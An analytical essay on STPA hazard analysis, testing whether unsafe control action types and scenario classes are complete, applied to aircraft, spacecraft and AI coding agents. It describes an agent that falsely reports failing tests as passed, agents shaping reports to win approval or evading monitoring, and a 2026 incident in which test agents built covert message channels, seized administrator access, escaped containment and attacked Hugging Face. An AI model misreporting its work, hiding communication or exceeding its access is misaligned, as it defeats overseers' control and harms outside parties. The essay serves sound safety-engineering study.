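The proof uses his definition of an unsafe control action, which has nine properties. The software guarantees the first eight, and the engineers check the ninth, which is that the combination can cause a hazard. Any unsafe control action has all nine properties, so it must be on a list of everything that has the first eight. But several of those eight only require that the command, the variables and the values come from the sets the engineers supplied, so the list is a superset only of the unsafe control actions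 that someone can express with those inputs.

Elsewhere in the thesis, Thomas acknowledges that the approach "is not infallible" and still relies on the user to identify the relevant variables and values. He adds that no method can avoid this task, since analysts who don't choose variables explicitly still have to think of hazardous contexts. This seems right, and it is a good reason to use the tables, but it does not make the search exhaustive. A team that thinks of its work as trimming may stop looking for new variables.

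If a context table omits a command, it contains no candidate unsafe control actions for that command. If it omits a value of a variable, some real situations have no row. A missing variable is harder to notice because every situation still has a row, but some rows are mixed, meaning that giving or withholding the command is hazardous in some of the states they cover and safe in others.

A worst-case analyst would mark giving the command as hazardous in a row if it was hazardous in any state the row covers. If the controller needed to give the command in another of those states, withholding it would also be hazardous, and the conflict check would flag the row. This could reveal some missing variables. But analysts can only mark a row this way if they have thought of the dangerous state, and by then they could add the missing variable themselves.

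### Shortcuts that can hide a hazardous row

Context tables for real systems would be unmanageable without simplification. Thomas recommends several ways to shrink them or fill them in faster, all of which depend on judgements that later readers may not notice.

Abstraction replaces many detailed conditions with one general one. His "emergency" column covers fire, smoke, toxic gas and anything else that requires evacuation, because the door controller should respond to all of them the same way. "Not aligned with a platform" is also an abstraction, covering both a train next to a tunnel walkway and a train on a high bridge. The table lists opening the doors in an emergency as safe in either place, but passengers on the bridge might step out and fall, so the row combines safe and unsafe cases.

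Discretisation divides a continuous quantity into a few ranges. Train speed has infinitely many values, but the door controller needs only "stopped" and "moving". The right boundary is not always this obvious. In the toy landing from the previous section, an aircraft at speed 4 needs 6 units of runway to stop, so an analyst might use the values "at least 6 units left" and "fewer than 6". Withholding Brake for one step uses up 4 units and leaves the speed unchanged, so withholding it is safe with 10 or more units left but hazardous with 6 to 9. Both cases fall under "at least 6", and an analyst who pictures an aircraft with plenty of runway will mark that row as safe.

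Thomas also describes software that merges values when distinguishing them doesn't change the marks, for example by reducing "high, normal, low" to "high, not high". This loses nothing if the marks are right, but if an analyst wrongly marked "low" as safe, merging removes the row where a reviewer might have spotted the error.

With rule-based filling, engineers write general rules and software applies them to the table. One rule for the steam valve is that closing it while the other cooling systems are inadequate risks overheating the reactor. This rule fills in half of the 16 rows. Thomas reports defining tables with hundreds of rows from a few such rules. The software can detect contradictory rules and rows that no rule covers, but it cannot detect a rule that is too general. If someone writes a rule that a whole group of contexts is safe, the software will treat those rows as finished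 even if some are unsafe.

### A coding agent that merges changes

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to write security fixes for its web service. The agent can issue the command Merge, which adds a change to a codebase, after which the new code runs. The target is either production, the live service that customers use, or a sandbox, a separate copy for experiments. Call a change "checked" if it has passed its tests and a reviewer has approved it. The analysis starts with two hazards:

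- HC-1: unchecked code can act on the production system;
- HC-2: the production system remains vulnerable although a checked fix is ready.

The hazards suggest three variables: whether the tests have passed, whether a reviewer has approved the change, and whether the target is production or the sandbox. These give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts and, since Merge is the only command under analysis, 16 candidates.

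| Row | Tests passed | Review approved | Target | Giving Merge | Withholding Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Production | Safe | Hazardous (HC-2) |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Sandbox | Safe | Safe |
| 3 | Yes | No | Production | Hazardous (HC-1) | Safe |
| 4 | Yes | No | Sandbox | Safe | Safe |
| 5 | No | Yes | Production | Hazardous (HC-1) | Safe |
| 6 | No | Yes | Sandbox | Safe | Safe |
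| 7 | No | No | Production | Hazardous (HC-1) | Safe |
| 8 | No | No | Sandbox | Safe | Safe |

Four of the 16 candidates are hazardous. The agent must merge in row 1 and must not merge in rows 3, 5 and 7, and the safety analysis allows either in the sandbox. There are no conflicts, partly because of how HC-2 is worded. Without the words "although a checked fix is ready", withholding Merge would also be hazardous in rows 3, 5 and 7. The company would then have to choose between releasing an unchecked fix and leaving a known vulnerability open, which is a real dilemma if attackers are already exploiting it.

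The table also helps with design. Thomas notes that a controller's process model must contain at least the variables in the hazardous contexts. An agent that receives no information about its target cannot reliably avoid row 7 while still using row 8.

Now suppose the engineers created the sandbox by copying production's configuration, including a working password for the customer database. The agent merges an unreviewed change that has failed its tests. The target is the sandbox, so this is row 8, which the table marks as safe. The code runs, connects to the live database and deletes customer records. This is HC-1, because unchecked code has acted on the production system.

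The event fits the "provided" type, so it doesn't count against the four types as labels. The analyst missed it because the table has no variable for whether the sandbox is isolated from production. Adding one doubles the contexts to 16 and the candidates to 32. Isolation makes no difference when the target is production, so the table simplifies to 12 rows. Giving Merge is hazardous in three of the new rows, where the sandbox has access to production and the change is unchecked.

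The analyst might have found this variable with a process model hierarchy, because whether code can act on production depends on what it can reach as well as where it runs. But the analyst would not have known from the hierarchy when to stop adding variables. The sandbox might also share a network, a login service or a build server with production, and each could be another variable.

The values are also incomplete. "Passed" and "not passed" cover every possibility, as does any pair of the form "X" and "not X", but "production" and "sandbox" do not. If the agent merges a change into a shared library that production will load later, the table has no row for the merge. Replacing "sandbox" with "anything other than production" would put the merge in the same row as harmless experiments. The analyst could instead add the variable "the change is harmful", with the values yes and no. That variable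 covers every possible change, but it only restates the danger, and neither the agent nor the engineers can observe it directly. A good table needs variables that cover every case and that someone can check, and it is hard to meet both requirements when the command can carry almost any program.

### Evidence from analysts and software

The evidence that context tables help analysts find more unsafe control actions comes mostly from people who have used them. Thomas says that applying the approach to spacecraft and air transport revealed safety requirements that nobody had considered during normal development. He does not report an experiment comparing analysts who used tables with analysts who did not, so it is hard to separate the effect of the tables from that of a second, careful look at the system.

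Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016), in *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach*, describe XSTAMPP, an open-source program that generates the combinations of variables for each command. For each combination, an analyst then judges whether providing the command is unsafe and whether not providing it is unsafe. The analyst considers three cases for providing the command: it is unsafe at any time, it is unsafe if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it is unsafe if it lasts too long or stops too soon.

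Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's example also uses a train door, and it shows how easily a variable can be left out. The controller receives a signal about emergencies, but the four variables listed for closing the door are the door's state, the train's position, the train's status and whether a person is in the doorway. Unless "train status" is meant to include emergencies, the program cannot generate the case in which the doors close during an evacuation, which is on Thomas's informal list. The example also starts with a requirement not to close the door on "a person or object", but its doorway variable covers only people. The example is meant to explain the method, but a full safety analysis could leave out variables in the same way.

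Analysts also vary in what they find. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) compared STPA with two other systems-based methods. The study tested whether analysts got the same results when they repeated an analysis, and how well the results matched a reference standard. Analysts using STPA identified the most risks, but its reliability and validity were only weak to moderate, and the three methods did not differ significantly. The larger number of risks is therefore weak evidence that STPA analysts came closer to a complete list. The study tested whole analyses rather than context tables. The tables might make results more consistent once analysts have agreed on the variables.

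Analysts also disagree when they investigate accidents. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme and Stanton had 30 experts apply three methods, including CAST, which rests on the same theory of accidents as STPA. The correlations were again weak to moderate, although analysts agreed with each other significantly more when they used CAST than when they used the other two methods. This is indirect evidence about STPA, because investigators of a past accident already know what went wrong.

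With little effort, a team can use a language model to suggest contexts it has missed. An early test, *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), asked a model for unsafe control actions and loss scenarios for a water heater, and had two human analysts assess the answers. Fewer than half were correct, according to the summary in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* by Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025).

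Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT to analyse an emergency braking system and the management of electricity demand. They concluded that it was not reliable enough to work without human intervention, but that it might outperform human experts if the collaboration were carefully designed. Prompts written specifically for STPA produced more relevant but typically less comprehensive results. When a model is used to fill gaps, the lost coverage matters more than the added relevance, because engineers can discard irrelevant suggestions themselves.

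Raeisdanaei and colleagues had better results with GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced. They gave it the control diagram of the Handbook's aircraft brakes, along with losses, hazards and examples, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions. Human annotators judged 39 correct and useful, 6 correct but useless and 5 incorrect. One output described the autobrake braking too late after a rejected takeoff, a situation that none of the Handbook's six autobrake examples mentions. A less convincing one linked a failure to engage the autobrake to aircraft flying too close together in the air.

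The 78% success rate is the share of the model's suggestions that were good, so it doesn't show how many unsafe control actions the model missed. The researchers fixed the number of suggestions at 50 in advance and had no complete list of unsafe control actions to compare them with. They also acknowledge that the model may have seen the Handbook's examples in training. In a separate test, the model checked 75 possible links between hazards and losses in the Handbook's appendix. It found every link that Leveson and Thomas had recorded and others they had apparently overlooked, such as the one between a non-patient's unnecessary radiation exposure and physical injury to a non-patient.

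Automated tools can also introduce errors. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* identifies several hazards in a tool that uses a language model for STPA, including a tampered system description that steers the analysis and guiding principles that change between runs. Either could produce a table that is well formatted but has the wrong rows.

*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) comes closer to measuring what such tools miss. Language models first extract the components of a control system, such as sensors and controllers, and an ordinary combinatorial procedure then generates the possible unsafe actions. As the number of prompts increased from one to four, recall (the share of correct items found) rose quickly and then levelled off at around 92%. The combinatorial step cannot recover the missing 8% and may add to the loss. If each candidate required two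 extracted items, and the models missed items independently, only about 85% of the candidates would appear. Recall also covers only items in the reference answers, so it would not reflect the omission of a condition like the password in the sandbox if the people who wrote the answers had missed it too.

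## Hazards that occur without an unsafe control action

Even a complete context table would list only unsafe control actions (UCAs), and some hazards arise when every command is right. Leveson and Thomas write that hazards "can also be caused without a UCA", when a command is carried out badly or not at all. The four types therefore do not cover all hazards, and how many an analysis misses in practice depends on how well analysts find the rest when they write loss scenarios in the fourth step.

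### Commands that go wrong on the way

To find these scenarios, an analyst takes a listed command and examines both the control path, which carries the command to the controlled process, and the process itself.

An aircraft may not slow as intended even when the autobrake sends Brake on landing. In the control path, the actuator may fail or respond slowly, or a wiring error may keep the command from reaching it. In the controlled process, the hydraulic pressure may be too low, the wheels may slide on a wet runway, or an earlier command may have put the brakes into an alternate mode that bypasses the autobrake. A failed hydraulic valve can also apply the brakes during a normal takeoff even though the autobrake sent no command. If the analysis covers security, the analyst also considers how an attacker could block a command or inject a false one.

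Whether a hazard arose "without a UCA" depends partly on how the analyst drew the control structure. In one accident described in the Handbook, a Navy pilot on a planned test aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile, as instructed. An antenna was in the way, so the aircraft's software, which was designed to substitute a missile in a better position, fired a live one. An analyst who treats the software as part of the control path will find no UCA, because the pilot gave a safe command and the path executed it wrongly. An analyst who treats the software as a controller will find a UCA of the "provided" type, because the software fired a live missile when the pilot had chosen a dummy.

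An analyst has the same choice with an AI agent, and can draw it as a tool that carries out an engineer's instructions or as a controller that issues its own commands to the codebase. Drawing it as a controller brings more of its behaviour under the four types. But redrawing can't turn every hazard into a UCA, because some hazards come from parts that make no decisions, such as a corroded valve. The analyst could extend the diagram to the maintenance crew, who perhaps should have replaced the valve, but some valves fail even when the crew has done everything right.

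### The four classes of scenario

*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) responds to a complaint that the UCA step works well but the scenario step feels ad hoc. It divides scenarios into four classes, each with a fixed form that the analyst fills in from a UCA. The table applies these classes to two UCAs: the Mars Polar Lander's computer shuts down the engines in the air, and the autobrake fails to brake on landing.

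| Class | Lander: shutdown command provided in the air | Autobrake: Brake not provided on landing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe controller behaviour | The sensors show that the lander is in the air, but the computer sends the shutdown command | The sensors show that the aircraft has landed, but the autobrake does not send Brake |
| 2. Unsafe feedback | The lander is in the air, but the sensors do not show it | The aircraft has landed, but the sensors do not show it |
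| 3. Unsafe control path | The computer sends no shutdown command, but the engines receive one | The autobrake sends Brake, but the brakes do not receive it |
| 4. Unsafe process behaviour | The engines receive no shutdown command, but they stop anyway | The brakes receive the command, but the aircraft does not slow down |

Classes 1 and 2 explain why a controller would commit the UCA. For classes 3 and 4, the analyst inverts the UCA by assuming that the controller did the right thing, then works out how the same effect could still occur.

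The fixed forms help analysts find causes that involve no broken parts. Thomas shows this with the lander's class 2 scenario. If the sensors work as specified and signal a touchdown, the vibration in the footpads must have exceeded some threshold. The analyst can ask the engineers what could shake the footpads that hard in the air. Two possible causes are the legs unfolding, which is what happened, and the forces from the parachute. The class 1 scenario helps the analyst find a requirement that was missing from the real software, which is that it should block a shutdown unless it has an active landing signal.

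Thomas also says that the formal structure "can enable mathematical proofs" of properties such as scenario coverage. He does not give a proof, but one is easy to reconstruct for a single UCA of the "provided" type. Suppose the process behaves as if it had received the unsafe command in the unsafe context. If the process did not receive the command, the scenario is class 4. If the process received it but the controller did not send it, the scenario is class 3. If the controller sent it and the process received it, the scenario is class 1 if the feedback showed the context and class 2 if it did not. The same argument works for a command that was not provided, with "received" and "sent" each negated, and for timing and duration if "received" is taken to mean "received at the right time".

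The argument fails if an analyst adds conditions to the classes. Carlucci and colleagues describe classes 3 and 4 as cases in which the controller receives correct feedback and gives the correct command, but something goes wrong afterwards. Thomas's forms do not mention feedback in those classes. If correct feedback were required, no class would cover a case in which the controller receives a false reading, gives the right command by luck, and the command is then lost.

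The proof also has to start from a listed UCA. Suppose a fuel truck with no driver rolls toward a parked aircraft. This is hazard H-4, since the aircraft is too close to another object, but no command to the aircraft's brakes would have caused or prevented it. An analysis of those brakes therefore has no UCA that leads to this scenario. An analyst could add the truck's driver and the command to set the truck's parking brake, but only after thinking of the truck. So the four classes, like the four types, are complete as labels for things the analyst has already listed.

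Filling in a class can also require knowledge that the diagram lacks. According to Leveson and Thomas, a control structure does not typically capture physical relationships, such as which parts are close together or how a fire would spread. They describe an aircraft battery that malfunctioned in 2013 and gave off smoke. Valves should have directed the smoke out of the aircraft, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered their control system. An analyst would have had a class for valves that fail to open, but might not have connected that failure with the battery.

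The evidence for the new procedure comes from its use in industry. Thomas lists fourteen applications in fields including aviation, nuclear power, cars and online services, and says every one uncovered critical scenarios that people had overlooked. Some were catastrophic flaws in aircraft control systems that had already passed certification. Thomas's companion slides, *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (2024), give the testing period as eight years. He also admits the procedure takes longer to teach and that it is unclear whether it takes longer to perform.

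These results suggest that the procedure is useful, but they come from its developer, and the slides omit how many scenarios each project found or missed. They are weak evidence of coverage, because a search can find scenarios that an earlier one missed and still be incomplete.

### Influence through feedback

A controller can also contribute to a hazard without giving an unsafe command itself, by misinforming another controller that then gives one. This matters a great deal for AI agents because much of their output is text for people to act on.

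Suppose the company that uses an AI agent to write security fixes now reserves the Merge command for a human engineer. The agent can edit code in a working copy and run tests, and it reports the results to the engineer. A change fails four tests, but the agent reports that every test passed. A reviewer has already approved the change, so the engineer merges it into production.

This is row 5 of the context table in the previous section. The analyst can write the UCA as "the engineer provides Merge when the change has failed its tests and the target is production" (HC-1). Its type is "provided", and the scenario is class 2 because the feedback did not show the true context. The command is a UCA even though the engineer may have done nothing blameworthy.

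The agent has committed no UCA. Editing a working copy was harmless, and running the tests was part of its job. The dangerous act was its false report, which the analyst listed as feedback, not as a command. The agent could also cause an omission by reporting that a sound and urgent fix had failed. The engineer would then withhold Merge in row 1, leaving production vulnerable (HC-2).

So the hazard came through another controller's UCA, not the agent's. Influence through feedback is therefore not a counterexample to the four types when an analyst applies them to the whole control structure. But it is a serious problem for an analyst who applies them only to the AI agent, finds no UCAs, and concludes that the agent is safe.

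### When a report is really a command

According to Leveson and Thomas, a controller, unlike a source of feedback, makes purposeful decisions to achieve goals, has authority over whatever is below it, and usually monitors and guides it. Being able to trigger a response does not by itself make something a controller. For example, a pilot who declares an emergency can make air traffic control respond, but does not control it.

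By this standard, the agent's test report is feedback, since the agent neither supervises the engineer nor has authority over them. The report would still be feedback if the engineer wrote a script that merged every change the agent reported as passing. It would then determine whether a merge happened, much as a Merge command would, but the Handbook also treats a temperature signal that causes a controller to switch on a fan as feedback.

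The purpose criterion suggests the opposite. Leveson and Thomas say that a component can supply feedback without being aware of any higher-level goal, whereas control actions always serve one. A thermometer does not choose a reading for its effect on the fan. But an agent rewarded in training for getting changes merged may choose a report because it makes a merge more likely, which would give the report the purpose of a control action without the authority.

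Leveson and Thomas respond to such worries in the Handbook by saying that mistakes about who controls whom usually have little effect on the results. If an analyst wrongly labels a control action as feedback, they will not examine it in the third step, but in the fourth they will consider what happens when that feedback is missing or delayed, and will identify the same scenarios.

In the merge example, the reply works if the analyst has listed Merge as one of the engineer's commands. The analyst starts from the engineer's UCA, reaches class 2 and writes down that the report shows passing tests although the tests failed. If the analysis covers security, the analyst is also prompted to consider how an adversary could spoof or tamper with the report. If Merge isn't listed, the analyst has no UCA to trace back to the false report and may never consider it.

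The reply is weaker at explaining why the report was false. For class 1 scenarios, Thomas tells analysts to examine the controller's responsibilities, including its "desired end states", which can be adaptive, meaning that the controller develops and changes them as needed. An analyst could naturally record a goal-directed learned controller's goals there. For class 2 scenarios, his common causes include missing, delayed, conflicting or incorrect information, inaccurate measurements, corruption and overload. "Incorrect" covers a false test report, but nothing on the list prompts the analyst to consider what the sender was trying to achieve. Thomas does not present these causes as exhaustive, so an analyst can add the sender's goals, but the method's prompts to examine goals apply to commands.

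This affects which remedy the analyst chooses. If the report was wrong because of corruption, a more reliable channel would help. If the agent chose to misreport, a perfect channel would deliver the false report perfectly. Redundancy can fail for the same reason. Thomas gives an illustrative safety assessment in which three touchdown sensors must all fail before the lander's software is fooled, with a likelihood of 10⁻⁹. That figure is what one would get from three sensors that each fail independently one time in a thousand:

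(10⁻³)³ = 10⁻⁹

But leg vibration can trigger all three at once without any of them failing. An agent that writes the test summary, the change description and the answers to the reviewer's questions is likewise a common cause. If it always misreports in all three or in none, and misreports one time in a thousand, the chance that all three are false is one in a thousand.

A better remedy is for the test server to send its results directly to the engineer. That makes the agent's summary unnecessary, although it helps only if the agent can't rewrite the tests. Another option is to list "report results" among the agent's control actions, despite its lack of authority. The report then gets its own row in the UCA table ("the agent reports a pass when the tests have failed") and its own class 1 scenarios, including those involving the agent's goals. Since the Handbook says such labels rarely matter,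 analysts lose little by choosing the one that leads them to examine a goal-directed sender more closely.

### What analysts of AI systems have recorded

Published analyses suggest that people can apply the four types to AI systems but do not always separate unsafe commands from other problems. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani et al., 2024) found that the step of identifying unsafe control actions transferred to AI with minimal modification but needed careful interpretation.

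Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, provides a table of UCAs that shows where this care is needed. Three of its entries do not fit the Handbook's rules:

- He files a reset that has no effect under "not providing". If the controller gave the reset command, it did provide it, and the failure is a class 3 or class 4 scenario. Under Thomas's wording of 2013, which included commands that are "not followed", the entry would have been correct.
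- He files misleading feedback under "providing". Unless the analyst has listed the message as a control action, it belongs in class 2, as a cause of someone else's UCA.
- He files another component's slow response under "wrong timing". That type concerns when a controller gives a command. A slow response belongs in class 3 or class 4, as with the slow brake actuator, or is a UCA of the other component if that component is a controller.

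All three problems are real and Mylius found them, so these entries are not evidence that the table missed hazards. They support the Handbook's view that mislabelling does limited damage to the search. Mislabelling can do more damage afterwards, when the analyst inverts each UCA into a constraint. Inverting "does not provide a reset" gives "the controller must provide a reset", a requirement the controller in this scenario has already met. The engineers need a requirement that the reset should work.

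Carlucci and colleagues follow the rules more closely. Their UCA table lists seven control actions and 22 UCAs across all three controllers in their model: the engineer, the oversight function and the agent. Sixteen UCAs belong to the two human controllers, such as the oversight function stopping an instance of the agent too late, after it has produced harmful outputs. The other six belong to the agent, whose two commands are to write code and to execute shell commands.

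For the fourth step, they used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios in Thomas's four classes, checked them, and had a second instance group them into general patterns. Of the 35 patterns they list, 16 belong to classes 3 and 4. In other words, nearly half describe ways in which a hazard could arise although the controller in question had given the right command. (The share depends on how the model grouped the scenarios, so it says nothing about how often such hazards occur.)

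Several of these patterns take an unusual form because the controlled process is itself an agent. In one, the command to shut down an agent works only if the agent cooperates. In another, the engineer stops the agent, but processes that it started earlier keep running. An aircraft brake might fail to respond because a pump has broken, but it would not start other processes that keep running after it stops. The second pattern can be a class 4 scenario for the engineer. If the analyst treats the agent as a controller, starting those processes could also count as a UCA by the agent, under "executes shell commands that exceed the scope of its task".

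One pattern, "feedback actively misleading", covers sources that send false or fabricated signals. Carlucci and colleagues place it in class 2 and link it to three UCAs, all of them omissions by people: the engineer does not shut down the agent, the engineer does not correct it, and the oversight function does not shut it down. Their table does not cover a person who merges faulty code because of a false report, since it contains no command to approve or merge a change, even though one of their hazards is that AI-generated outputs enter the codebase without effective independent verification. They kept the model deliberately simple and call the results exploratory, so this omission is not a flaw in STPA, but it shows that the fourth step can miss influence through feedback when the third step did not list the recipient's command.

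### Gradual erosion without a discrete failure

Hazards can also develop slowly, while everyone does their job more or less as usual. To look for these, Carlucci and colleagues supplemented STPA with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which concerns variability in ordinary work, and Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which checks whether the description of a planned system assigns every control task to someone. The three methods produced different findings.

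They used STECA to look for gaps in what AI companies and regulators have published about how companies oversee AI systems used internally. Four control actions had no named owner, including the authority to pause or restrict a model and the duty to report safety incidents. They also found someone with authority to expand a model's deployment but no one with authority to reduce it. They point out that companies may have filled these roles without disclosing it. Such gaps are hard to record in a UCA table because every UCA statement begins with a source. An analyst can write "the pause command is not provided", but if nobody can give the command, the analyst has no controller to name as the source and has to return to the control structure.

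The scenarios found with STPA arose from slow monitoring, slow decision procedures and people's excessive trust in automation. These causes would mostly lead a person to give the right command too late or not at all.

With FRAM, an analyst models work as a set of functions whose outputs feed into one another. Carlucci and colleagues used six, including developing software with the agent, integrating changes into the codebase, monitoring the agent and setting policies. The analyst then works out what would happen if several functions were at the edge of their normal range at once, though each was still acceptable. A slightly vague instruction, a slightly hurried review and a slightly late alert may each be harmless alone but dangerous together. The companies whose practices Carlucci and colleagues drew on review the agent's sessions only after the sessions end, so a warning may arrive after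 an engineer has merged the change.

They found four patterns through which well-designed controls could weaken. The right-hand column of the table below gives a UCA that an STPA analyst could have written for each pattern. These UCAs are not from their paper.

| FRAM pattern | What changes | A matching unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated control drift | Exceptions accumulate and staff remove alert rules that seem useless, while review requirements stay the same as the volume of code grows | The policy team does not tighten review requirements when the volume exceeds what reviewers can handle (not provided) |
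| Model swap | A new model runs under monitoring calibrated for the old one | The company deploys the model before recalibrating the monitoring (wrong order) |
| Codebase saturation | Tests and documentation written by the agent become the standard for judging its later code | Engineers do not add independent tests when the agent has written most of the existing ones (not provided) |
| Rationale-anchored review | The reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with the code and checks whether the code matches it | The reviewer approves a faulty change (provided) |

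Each pattern has a matching UCA, so gradual erosion does not refute the four types as labels. This is expected from the safety-game argument, as long as the model includes the people who set policy and the context includes the accumulated drift. The theory behind STPA also allows for slow change. Leveson and Thomas list control algorithms that become inadequate over time among the causes of UCAs. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* uses control structures to describe both gradual disempowerment and sudden escapes by AI systems.

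As a search method, however, STPA missed something that FRAM found. None of the commands in the right-hand column appears in the UCA table that Carlucci and colleagues drew up, so applying the four types to every listed command would not have produced these entries. The fourth pattern is especially relevant because it is another case of influence through feedback, in which the agent's explanation shapes a human's decision to approve its code. The FRAM analysis identified this pattern because integrating changes was one of its six functions, whereas the STPA model had no corresponding command. A more detailed STPA model might have captured much of what was missed, but the analysts would have needed a reason to add the detail.

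Writing the UCAs is easier than knowing when their contexts hold. No single policy exception marks the point at which reviewers become overloaded. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that companies track the number of changes relative to reviewers' capacity, the delay between an alert and an intervention, and the number and age of permission exceptions. An analyst could use these measures as variables in a context table, although someone would still have to decide where the safe range ends.

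They did not show that the four patterns occur in practice. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but their only sources were public documents in which companies describe their own work. They also discarded two candidate patterns, one because it was unrealistic under the controls they had assumed and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

FRAM is also limited because it assumes that variability comes from people and machines doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that strategically evaded monitoring to pursue its own goals would violate that assumption. None of the four patterns requires such an agent. In rationale-anchored review, for example, faulty code can get through even when the agent believes its explanation and the reviewer is careful. If the agent instead wrote the explanation to win approval, the analyst would do better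 to treat the explanation as a control action and examine the agent's goals, because FRAM is not designed to analyse that kind of choice.

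## Actions outside the designed action set

An analyst has to list a command before examining how it could be unsafe. Listing the autobrake's commands was easy because its engineers gave it a single output. An AI agent that can run programs can do far more than anyone has written down. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing on security exercises escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fault in cases like this could lie in the four types or in the list of commands to which analysts apply them.

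### The closed list

Thomas's formal definition of a UCA includes a requirement that looks too obvious to matter: the command must belong to the set of commands that its source controller can provide. If A(SC) stands for that set, the requirement is

CA ∈ A(SC)

For the autobrake, A(SC) contains only Brake, and for the train door controller it contains four commands. In both cases, the controller can send only the commands that engineers have listed. This stops being true once a controller has a shell, a program that carries out typed instructions.

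If A(SC) means the listed commands, a harmful output that nobody listed is not a UCA. Every UCA still fits one of the four types, but only because the definition excludes unlisted outputs, and any harm they do has to count as a hazard that arose without a UCA. If A(SC) instead means everything the agent could output, the definition excludes nothing, and Thomas's two basic types still cover every UCA. But nobody can write out such a set, so software that pairs each command with each context lacks the list of commands it needs.

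The set of actions available to an agent with a shell can grow after an analyst has listed them. The agent can write a program, or install someone else's, and running it is a command that may not have existed when the analyst made the list. A browser has a similar effect, because every website has its own buttons and forms. The number of possible commands is a smaller problem. The 95 printable ASCII characters can form 95²⁰, or about 3.6 × 10³⁹, strings of 20 characters, but nearly all are gibberish and an analyst could group the rest.

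The Handbook's remark that engineers would never include a command that is unsafe in every context also does not hold for an agent with a shell. Engineers chose the autobrake's command deliberately, but when they give an agent a shell, they include every instruction the machine accepts, such as one that erases a customer database and all its backups. It is hard to think of a context in which a coding agent should do that. The "provided" type still covers this command, with "always" as the context. But a context table holds the command fixed and varies the circumstances, while here the analyst needs to vary the command, as HAZOP's guide word "other than" prompts a team to do.

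Leveson and Thomas are more confident, writing that STPA can identify "unknown unknowns" early in development and that it handles unintended as well as intended functionality. This is plausible for a machine with a fixed set of outputs, where unintended behaviour is mostly ordinary commands given at the wrong time. An analyst can extend the method to agents by listing one very broad command, as Carlucci and colleagues did with "execute shell commands". Their UCA about shell commands that exceed the scope of the agent's task covers most of what OpenAI's agents did in July, but an engineer trying to prevent such commands would still have to work out which ones exceed that scope.

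### Three ways past the list

An agent can repurpose a listed command, use a listed command to reach an unlisted one, or have an effect through a channel that isn't in the analyst's model. All three happened inside OpenAI's research environment.

OpenAI's agents could install software packages from an internal repository using shared credentials. In May 2026, agents in training runs began to leave notes there for other agents. OpenAI explains in its August technical report on the Hugging Face incident that the agents built this message board by repurposing the credentials it had issued them, without needing a security flaw. The UCA would be "the agent writes to the repository when agents that should be isolated from it can read what it writes", and its type is "provided". The types and the list of commands cover this action, but the analyst's table would have lacked a context variable for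 who can read the repository, just as the coding agent's table lacked one for the live password in the sandbox.

The list of control actions fails when an agent gains access to a command that nobody gave it. On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation used a flaw in the repository's software to obtain administrator powers, and they could run their own commands on its server until 4 July. An analyst who had listed only "install a package" would have had no row for "create an administrator account". If the analyst had included that row, the event would have been an ordinary case of the "provided" type.

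Leveson and Thomas give a good example of an unmodelled channel that involves no AI. Washington state's car ferries once came to a standstill because a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off, and the motion of the ferries triggered it. The crews had presumably given all the right commands, but nobody modelling a ferry would have connected sailing with a rental car's security system.

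OpenAI's repository contained a channel of this kind. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the software did not separate its users' activity, so agents could notice one another's installations before any of them had tried to communicate. An agent that installed a package as part of its job revealed its existence to the others without giving any further command.

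In such cases, the error is in the control structure. An analyst who knows about the channel can draw it and add a context such as "when other agents can see the installation". But some effects, such as the load an agent puts on a shared computer, accompany everything it does and can't be traced to a particular command. The safety-game argument assumes there are no such effects. If one causes a hazard, it counts against the claim that every hazard comes through a UCA, but it doesn't affect the labels.

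### The Hugging Face attack, sorted by type

The attack grew out of ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. They report that the evaluation launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 agents, all meant to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. By OpenAI's account, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They gained administrator-level access across several clusters of machines less than 13 hours after first running code on a single worker.

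The dates and events in the table come from OpenAI. The types and the last column do not.

| Date (2026) | Event | Controller and type | Could an analyst have listed it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents leave messages for one another in the repository | Agent: provided | Unlikely before May, easily afterwards |
| 27 June | On-call staff let an evaluation continue after an alert | Staff: Stop not provided | Yes |
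| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cyber evaluations while there are still ways out of the environment | Company: Resume provided too early | Yes |
| From 8 July | Agents reach the public internet | Agent: provided | Yes, but not by which route |
| 8–13 July | Agents keep working on tasks that may have no solution | Evaluation system: Run applied too long | Perhaps |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | Agent: provided | Only in general terms |
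| 20 July | OpenAI stops the evaluation a week after the attack has ended | Staff: Stop provided too late | Yes |

All four types appear in the table, and no event needs a fifth. This is only weak evidence that the four types are exhaustive, because someone who already knows what happened can usually describe it to fit one of them. The last column matters more, and its answers depend a good deal on whose command was unsafe.

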